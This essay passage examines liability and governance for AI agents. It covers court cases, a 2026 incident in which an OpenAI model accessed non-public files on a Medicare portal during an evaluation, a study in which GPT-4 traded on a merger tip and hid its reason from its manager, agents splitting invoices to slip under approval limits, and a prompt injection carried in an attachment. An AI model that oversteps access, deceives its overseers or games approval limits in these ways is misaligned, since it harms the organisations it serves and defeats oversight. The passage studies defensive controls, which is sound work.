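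The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL, attributes an automated system's actions in whatever way the parties have agreed. If they have no such agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out such actions, even if nobody intended or foresaw it. The Model Law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

Under a separate rule in the model law, the other side can't rely on an action if the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it, and the other side knew this or could reasonably have been expected to know. If the invoice agent accepted a supplier's email raising the price of cardboard a hundredfold, the contract would be the company's, but the supplier could not hold it to the price. If the rise were 8 percent, the company would be bound by it. The outcome still depends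 on what somebody knew, as it did in *Quoine*, but under this rule a court considers the company's reasonable expectations and the knowledge of the person trying to profit, and it can examine both parties.

Outside contract, the best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but a page it linked to contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

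The case is often cited for more than it decided. It binds no other court, the sum was small, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. But it shows how little intention matters in a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Nobody asked whether someone at Air Canada had meant to mislead Moffatt, or could have predicted what the chatbot would tell him.

An American case extends the reasoning to the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that employers' screening software unlawfully rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed against Workday, the software's maker, on the theory that employers had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. She declined to distinguish software decision-makers from human ones, reasoning that doing so could gut anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to go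 forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. The surviving claim concerns the software's unequal effects and doesn't require proof of intent, but neither ruling decided whether Workday is liable.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School generalize from such examples in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, rules that depend on intention would leave the programs and the people behind them less exposed to liability than a human doing the same thing. They propose holding the people and companies that design and deploy a program to objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care. For the invoice agent, the auditor would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested the agent against the company's approval limit before letting it pay anyone, instead of asking why the agent split the bill.

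It is hard to decide what counts as reasonable care in deploying agents when nobody has done it for long. If every company deploys them carelessly, carelessness looks normal. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they carried no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs had them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions.

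### Where the law still wants a guilty mind

Some wrongs can't be restated this way because they depend on intention. Suppose the invoice agent, told to recover overpayments, emails a supplier that a pallet never arrived when the warehouse record shows that it did. The supplier can get its money back whatever anyone intended. But fraud also requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and the clerk never saw the email.

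Insider dealing raises a similar problem. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) ran a simulated trading firm in which GPT-4 received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 usually bought the shares, although it had been told that such trades were illegal, and then hid the reason from its manager. If that happened at a real firm, no employee would have both known the secret and made the trade. Prosecutors might try to combine what different people in the firm knew, as the judges did with State Farm's claims staff, but American courts disagree over whether that approach applies to securities fraud.

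Under an unusual rule in Australia's federal criminal code, a court can find that a company intended an offence, without finding a guilty director, if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. But the rule applies to acts by a company's employees, agents and officers, and it isn't clear that software counts as an agent in that sense.

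### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an evaluation. When it couldn't get the figures, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal holds totals, not patients' records, and OpenAI says its review found no sign that the model had accessed any patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and nobody has disputed this.

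The sequence below comes mostly from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in Australian time. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent opened the files.

| Date | What happened | Days since |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
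| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions in parliament | 109 |

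Identity and approval controls played no part in finding out who was responsible. The agent had no account on the portal, so investigators had no login to trace. The portal refused some requests automatically, so no person was involved who might have asked why they kept coming.

An audit did identify who was responsible, but it did so 54 days late and using OpenAI's own records. The company found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs, a search prompted by the separate attack on Hugging Face. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The review was costing more than US$500,000 a day, which few other companies could spend. OpenAI did not have to tell anyone about the incident. Both it and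 Anthropic acknowledged that notifying victims was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

People, not unpredictable machines, caused the delay from 12 August onwards, and every organisation has delays like it. OpenAI took 29 days to send an email, and the news took nine more to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

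The first 54 days look avoidable too. By October OpenAI was monitoring its models in real time during tests, and it told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility, and the model's unpredictability does not explain it.

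A senior person from the company flew to Sydney to apologise and explain, but whether anyone is criminally liable is a separate question. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, called agents "a poor fit" for offences such as unauthorised access to data. A prosecutor would have to prove the knowledge or intention of whoever deployed the agent, which is very hard when the operator neither directed nor foresaw what it did. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. American law has the same difficulty, and Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that two senators have proposed extending the federal hacking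 statute to "AI agent operators".

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including mandatory reporting and consideration of a new offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, summarising the *Guardian*, says the offence would apply to developers whose models do harm if they had not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Australia has had a comparable offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits that offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it.

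The bribery offence requires a person to have committed a crime. When an agent causes the harm, there may be no such person, so the new offence would have to define the harm by what happened, such as files being opened without permission, and base liability on the company's failure to take precautions. Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government hasn't yet defined what level of knowledge or negligence would make a company liable.

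California's attorney general filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI will contest the allegations and says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. California's unfair-competition law does not require proof that a business meant any harm. If the figure is right, it also matters to the moral argument, because anyone could have predicted another loss of control, even though nobody could have predicted what the agents would do.

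### What a named owner has to be able to do

To avoid these problems, organisations often name an owner who answers for an agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* claims that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. But adding a name to a register only creates a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame without having control. If OpenAI had listed an owner for the run that reached the Medicare portal, that person would have learned about it only in August, like everyone else.

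Matthias's conditions, knowledge and control, are a fair test of whether the title means anything. British financial regulation already applies a similar test to people. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank has defined responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise her only if it shows that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken.

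In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank properly checked whether the supplier running the new system was ready, though he had not caused the failure himself. An agent's owner is in much the same position towards the company that supplies its model.

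Suppose the accounts manager becomes the owner of the invoice agent. She would need to know what the agent is for, which systems it can reach and which company rules apply to what it does there. Someone would have to tell her when the model, instructions or tools change, preferably beforehand. She wouldn't need to understand the model's weights, just as Abarca didn't need to read the supplier's code.

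The owner also has to hear about errors soon enough to act on them. The agent handles about 4,000 invoices in a month of 20 working days. If it wrongly splits one a week, four of the month's invoices are wrong. An auditor who samples 50 invoices a month has about a 5 percent chance each month of finding any of the four, so the owner would wait about 20 months on average to learn of the problem. She would learn of it within a day if she received a report every morning listing suppliers paid more than once the day before.

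The manager also has to be able to stop the agent. IBM's paper suggests asking whether the company can revoke an agent's authority "instantly—everywhere". Revoking it everywhere is harder, because switching off the invoice agent doesn't stop a matching agent it has already started or a payment the bank will release at midnight. When Summer Yue's own agent was deleting her email, she had to run to another computer to stop it. The manager should be able to stop hers without asking the IT department, and should have tried it at least once on an ordinary day.

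Of the powers an agent's owner needs, companies are least likely to grant the power to say no beforehand. An owner who can't narrow the agent's permissions, postpone a new model version or refuse to launch is answering for other people's decisions. She also needs enough time, since someone who owns 40 agents alongside her usual job is unlikely to know much about any of them. A manager who lacks these powers should decline the title of owner in writing.

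If she has these powers, she is responsible for how she used them, but not for every act of the agent as though she had done it herself. For the first split invoice, the auditor would ask whether she knew that the approval limit applied to single payments, and whether she had any way of seeing two payments together. If neither she nor anyone she consulted had thought of the problem, the company may have to treat that split as an accident and pay for it. If the agent splits another invoice next month and she has changed nothing, the auditor can hold her responsible even though nobody intended that one either, because she now knows it can happen.

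## Would it be better to control the action than the actor?

The accounts manager now knows that the invoice agent can split an invoice, and she has to decide what to change. She could change the agent by rewriting its instructions or moving to a newer model. Or she could leave the agent alone and change the conditions under which the company pays out money, whoever or whatever requests the payment.

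*Governing Actions, Not Agents* argues for changing the conditions under which an action is allowed, using the example of a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug in the United States. She needs a verified patient record, a check against the patient's other medicines and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a different source. Nobody monitors her reasoning while she decides. The example makes the proposal look slightly stronger than it is, because medicine also controls the doctor. She trained for years, a medical board can take away her licence, and the registration is itself a check on who is acting. Still, a pharmacist can refuse a prescription that lacks any of the three requirements without judging what the doctor intended.

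### Evidence before the payment

Under this proposal the agent never holds a credential for the payment system. It acts as a courier and carries evidence to a service that does hold one, which the paper calls a hub. A payment to the packaging supplier would go like this:

1. The agent asks the hub to authorise one act, such as paying $4,600 against order PO-7731. The hub sends back a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it needs.
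2. The agent takes the identifier to each source on the list. The warehouse system confirms that the goods arrived, and the purchasing system confirms that the order is open. Each signs a statement that contains the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent returns the statements. The hub checks every signature, rejects any statement that has expired or belongs to another request, and stops if one is missing.
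4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts. If the rule permits the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a token that works only for this payment. Otherwise no money moves.

The agent can't forge a delivery confirmation, because it doesn't have the warehouse's signing key, and it can't reuse last week's confirmation. Accountants have long compared the invoice, the order and the delivery record before paying, a check called a three-way match. The invoice agent did its own matching, so the company had only the agent's work to rely on.

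The paper's example of releasing software shows why the idea appeals to organisations whose agents write code. Code can be released only if its tests pass and cover at least 80 percent of it, two reviewers approve, no review comment remains open and a scan finds no serious vulnerabilities. The rule is the same however the agent arrived at the code. This kind of control wouldn't apply to the invoice agent's matching script, which nobody releases, but it would apply to any payment that the script led to.

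The hub can confirm that the warehouse signed a statement, but not that the pallets are there. Statements expire because an order may change between the check and the payment. Each extra source is also another system that can fail. If the hub, the warehouse system and the purchasing system each work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, all three work at once only about 97 percent of the time. The paper concedes that the delay and the engineering may be out of proportion for routine operations.

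If the goods had arrived, the two payments from the split invoice would both pass, because the orders for $4,600 and $2,800 were real. The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't stop an agent that "decomposes a harmful goal into individually legitimate governed steps", and compares this to a doctor who writes a proper prescription for an improper purpose.

### Forty payments of $4,900

Suppose the same agent receives an invoice for $196,000. It finds no order for that amount, but the same supplier has 40 open orders, so it covers the full invoice by posting $4,900 against each. The manager approves only payments above $5,000, so she sees none of these. At two seconds a payment, the agent would finish in 80 seconds.

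The obvious repair is a limit on the total, but the company has to decide what to total and over how long:

| The manager must approve if | Paid without her when all 40 arrive together | How $4,900 payments still get past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One payment exceeds $5,000 | $196,000 | They already do |
| The supplier's total for the day exceeds $5,000 | $4,900 | One payment each working day moves the full $196,000 in eight weeks |
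| The supplier's total over 30 days exceeds $5,000 | $4,900 | One payment every 30 days moves about $60,000 a year |
| The invoice exceeds $5,000 | Nothing | The supplier sends 40 separate invoices |

A longer period catches more, but it also sends the manager more ordinary invoices to approve. The packaging supplier's $7,400 invoice would exceed the 30-day limit by itself, so she would have to approve nearly everything from the company's larger suppliers.

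A rule based on the invoice total fits the original problem best, because the company wanted the manager to look at large bills but wrote its rule about payments. That total would have to come from outside the agent, for instance from the system that scans incoming invoices. The daily total would complement this rule by catching a supplier who sends 40 small invoices at once.

Some fraudulent payments would get through any combination of these controls. A false invoice for $4,900 from a supplier who sends nothing else is under every limit in the table. The delivery check would catch it if the invoice were for cardboard, but not if it were for consultancy, which involves no delivery. If one fraudster has 40 supplier names, the company would need to total payments by bank account. A cap on the company's total payments helps less than it seems to. The company normally pays $200,000 a day (200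 invoices averaging $1,000), so a daily cap of $250,000 would still let through ten extra payments of $4,900.

The company also has to keep one running total of payments for all its agents. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two agents that each stay within their own spending limit but together exceed what the company authorised. Even a shared total can fail if two agents read it at the same moment, because both find that the supplier has received nothing today and both pay. To prevent this, the payment system has to reserve the amount before it lets either payment go ahead.

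Banking law has dealt with split payments for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, adding up what one customer deposits in a day. Customers could avoid the report by spreading deposits over several weeks, so since 1986 federal law has made it a crime to split deposits for that purpose. The offence depends on the customer's purpose, so a company can't rely on it when nobody can establish why an agent split payments.

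### Refusing what nobody has defined

A limit on payments works only if the agent can't move money another way, such as by offsetting a supplier's credit against a bill. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore refuse any type of action that nobody has defined. Each refused action goes on a list, where a person can decide whether to define it and write a rule for it. If the invoice agent tried to offset a credit before anyone had defined that action, the accounts would not change, and the agent's owner would find the attempt on the list.

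An employee who gets an error message reads it and stops, but an agent may retry hundreds of times, so the system's list has one line for each type of action instead of one for each attempt. The list includes the names of the action's fields but not their values, because nobody has yet determined which values are confidential.

The scheme depends on how narrowly the owner defines each action. If she tires of the list and permits "run a script" as a single action, refusing unknown actions no longer protects anything a script can reach. The invoice company could avoid this by running scripts without access to the network or the accounts, except through calls that are checked like every other action. The agent could then write any matching script it liked, and the script could only propose payments.

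Oswal and Cadeddu list several drawbacks. Every action waits for a network call, a decision and a written record before it takes effect. Each governed agent needs a companion program, a "sidecar", to obtain its credentials, which they call the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met. Integrating the first agent takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it. If the checking service goes down, every agent that depends on it stops, because letting actions through during an outage would remove the guarantee that they are checked. The delay may be the smallest drawback, since a similar service by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues took about 10 milliseconds per decision in a small load test, and a language model usually takes seconds to choose its next step.

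Refusing an action outright can also be a mistake when the action is sensible but new. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send unknown actions to a person for review, so useful work can continue, but people have more requests to read.

Kaul and colleagues address actions that are defined and permitted but still unwise at the time. For example, an agent may be allowed to issue refunds up to a set amount, but a refund within that amount might still need a manager's agreement or the customer's consent, or might fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. They compare each action with the agent's permissions, with rules its owner has signed, and with the receiving site's description of what the action does there, including whether it is reversible, and apply the strictest result. A manager can satisfy a requirement for review but can't approve an action that the agent's permissions exclude.

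### Passing on less than you have

The invoice agent handed hard cases to a matching agent, which posted the payments itself. The matching agent didn't need permission to do that. The company could have let it read purchase orders and return a suggestion, and left payment to the invoice agent. Darapaneni and colleagues require that, at every handoff, the receiving agent's permissions be a subset of the sender's.

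Their example is an Indian revenue office where agents handle citizens' complaints. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The agent that reads it includes the instruction in a summary and asks the next agent to issue the refund. The software that manages the handoff compares this request with the sending agent's own permissions. The sender can't make payments, so the next agent receives only the permission to update the complaint's status, which blocks the refund even if the system doesn't recognise the attachment as an attack.

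To estimate what this is worth, the book models a task that passes through several handoffs. At each one there is an 8 percent chance that an agent requests more authority than the sender has. If agents simply inherit whatever they ask for, the task stays in bounds only if this never happens, and the chance of that is 0.92 multiplied by itself once per handoff. Narrowing refuses 95 percent of the excessive requests, which leaves a 0.4 percent chance at each handoff. A final check on the action itself refuses 90 percent of what remains. For eight handoffs:

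```
inherited authority          1 - (1 - 0.08)^8          = 48.7%
narrowing at each handoff    1 - (1 - 0.08 x 0.05)^8   = 3.16%
narrowing and a final check  3.16% x 0.10              = 0.32%
drift from the goal          1 - (1 - 0.05)^8          = 34%
```

The arithmetic is right, but the book chose the inputs and calls them "illustrative". With a 1 percent chance of overreach at each handoff, the figure for inherited authority would be 7.7 percent. Narrowing reduces out-of-scope acts by a factor of 15 to 20 in both cases, but this follows almost entirely from the assumption that it refuses 95 percent of them. The book also reports simulations of 20,000 tasks for each chain length, with nearly the same results. These confirm the formula but are not evidence about real agents. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the model treats handoffs as independent, though one attacker who controls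 the first input could influence all of them.

Drift is when an agent reinterprets the task in a way that needs no extra permission. The split invoice was drift, because the agent had permission to make both payments. The 34 percent works out to about 5 percent per handoff, and neither narrowing nor the final check reduces that rate.

The book concludes that removing any handoff does more good than any classifier. Its numbers don't support this for out-of-scope acts, because going from eight handoffs to seven only lowers the 48.7 percent to 44.2, far less than narrowing does. The advice is better for drift, because removing one handoff lowers it from 34 to 30 percent and nothing else in the model reduces it.

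Companies that want to narrow what an agent can do at each handoff mostly have to build that themselves. According to the book, neither of the two common protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), carries the sender's limits across a handoff.

### Approval signed in advance

Drift happens within an agent's permissions, so a company can only catch it by comparing what the agent did with what somebody wanted. One way to do this is to have the person state her limits beforehand, in a form that software can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for this purpose in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards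 for signing in.

The protocol's central document is a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, sets out how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with the user's limits, such as the permitted shops and items and a budget.
2. A separate screen shows her the limits and takes her signature. The specification forbids a language model from running this screen.
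3. The agent finds something to buy, and the shop signs the contents of the basket.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that one basket with its own key and presents both mandates.
5. Ordinary code at the shop and at the payment provider checks the basket against the limits before any money moves.

A mandate fills part of the gap in the clerk's token, because it records limits that a person saw and signed.

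It records only what fits into its fields, though. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can check the price, but someone has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets, and the agent drafts that list. The user can reject it if she reads it and knows the seating plan. A shop that is unsure it can meet the request may also ask her to confirm.

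The forty-payment trick would be harder under AP2, because one open mandate is meant to cover one purchase, and the agent must not present it again unless the previous attempt failed. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. It protects the user only if someone who sees every payment, such as the payment provider, also refuses the second use. A company that pays the same supplier every week would need a mandate with a running total instead of a single-use one, which the protocol's design permits as an extension. The current version doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

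Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, mainly identifies the agent. Shopping agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell them from other automated traffic. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2, since it keeps a signed record of what the cardholder authorised.

### Inferring what the person wanted

Most requests to agents come without a mandate. "Pay the invoices that match" covers thousands of cases that the clerk hasn't thought about. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that different paths to the same goal can have different effects, so permission to take one path needn't cover another. The clerk's agent paid the invoice by a path she would probably have ruled out if asked.

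Intent-based access control tries to judge each request against the task. Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, describes a large retailer whose agent could read transaction records and write to a staging ledger, and combined the two in a way no person would have approved. Nobody had stolen a password or broken a firewall rule. Banerjee proposes that the system check what task the agent has declared, whether its actions so far look normal for that task, and whether it is requesting more access than the task needs. Each credential would name the task and expire when the task ends.

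Short-lived credentials for a single task are sensible regardless of the merits of Banerjee's other proposals. But a signature on the declared task shows only what the agent declared, and an agent that works out new steps as it goes may have no normal pattern of behavior to compare its actions with. Banerjee's evidence is his own experience with clients, and he gives no error rates.

Someone or something also has to decide whether a request fits the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to do this: people can express what they want through policies, approvals and settings, or a language model can infer it. The paper's example is an agent trying to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, so a list of forbidden commands can't settle it.

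If a model infers the policy, the company is again trusting a model. According to *MetaPermit* (2026), systems that work this way can produce different policies for similar tasks from one run to the next, and a policy is only right if the model understood the task. In the invoice example, a model might decide on one run that paying in two parts against two real orders counts as "paying what matches", and on another that the clerk meant one order per invoice. Both are reasonable readings of her sentence. Anthropic's classifier had the same trouble with a request to clean up some work.

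*MetaPermit* has the model only infer attributes of the request, and a fixed policy uses them to decide what to do. Identical attributes therefore always lead to the same decision, which an auditor can check. However, a wrong attribute will also consistently lead to a wrong decision.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) limits the damage in another way, using a certificate of the user's intent that can only remove permissions the agent already has. A wrong certificate may stop the agent from doing its job or leave it with a permission it should have lost, but it never gives the agent a new one. According to the paper, the stronger guarantee that the agent stays within what the user requested holds only if the certificate is sound.

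A company can control where information flows instead of guessing at intent. *MetaPermit* describes an earlier design in which one model plans from trusted input and a separate, quarantined model handles outside data such as web pages or invoices. On AgentDojo, a test with 97 tasks and 629 attacks, the design completed 77 percent of the tasks and almost no attacks succeeded, but the models processed 2.8 times as much text. The design would help if a line in the invoice had asked for two payments, but not if the idea of splitting the invoice had come from the planning model.

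### Which of these anyone has tested

The controls with the longest record are the trading limits that brokers have had to apply since the SEC's 2010 rule. Little of the work on agents has reached that stage:

| Proposal | What exists | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Attested preconditions (*Governing Actions, Not Agents*) | Demonstration code and two worked examples | None |
| Refusal of undefined actions (Oswal and Cadeddu) | A few private pilots | No measured outcomes |
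| Strictest of three verdicts (Kaul and colleagues) | A design and a plan for testing it | None yet |
| Narrowing along a chain (Darapaneni and colleagues) | Example code and a model | Calculations from chosen inputs |
| Signed mandates (AP2) | A specification and sample programs | No error or dispute rates in the specification |
| Intent certificates (*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*) | A prototype | Small tests, including 176 synthetic tasks |
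| Typed evidence with fixed rules (Mohsenzadegan and colleagues) | A working service | 60,000 synthetic cases and 150 that people labelled |

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues present the most evidence for controlling actions. Their system lists the kinds of evidence each action needs, such as a test report and a plan for undoing the change. It sends the action to a person if any of that evidence is missing, and it never lets a permission override a prohibition. On 60,000 generated cases, it chose correctly 98.9 percent of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Ordinary role-based permissions wrongly allowed the action in about half of all cases.

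Those cases were generated with the system's logic in mind, so the comparison with role-based permissions was bound to favour it. The tests that switched off parts of the system are more useful. It wrongly allowed 28.7 percent of cases without the evidence check and 12.8 percent without the rule that sends unknown actions to a person.

The other 150 cases were invented situations based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them separately and agreed on every one, allowing 80 actions, sending 20 for review and refusing 50. The system agreed with them on 120 cases. In the other 30, it asked for a review of an action they had allowed, so it delayed more than a third of the allowed actions. An ordinary language model, Gemma 4, agreed with the people on 146 cases. Neither the system nor Gemma 4 allowed an action that the people had refused or sent for review.

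The result weakens the assumption that fixed rules are the safe choice and that their only drawback is some inconvenience, but it doesn't show that a model is the better gatekeeper. Only 70 of the cases called for a refusal or a review, so a system that wrongly permitted none of them could still have a true error rate of about 4 percent. The larger test, which included forged signatures and contradictory evidence, didn't cover Gemma. Fixed rules also have the advantage that an auditor can rerun them.

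If the invoice company's rules held up harmless payments at the same rate, the manager would get about 75 needless approval requests a day from 200 payments. That is past the point where Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing requests. Rules written for the company's own payments would probably do better than rules for Austrian public administration. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend making the rules more specific without loosening the prohibitions. Someone at the company would have to write those rules and revise them whenever the agent found another reasonable way to pay a bill.
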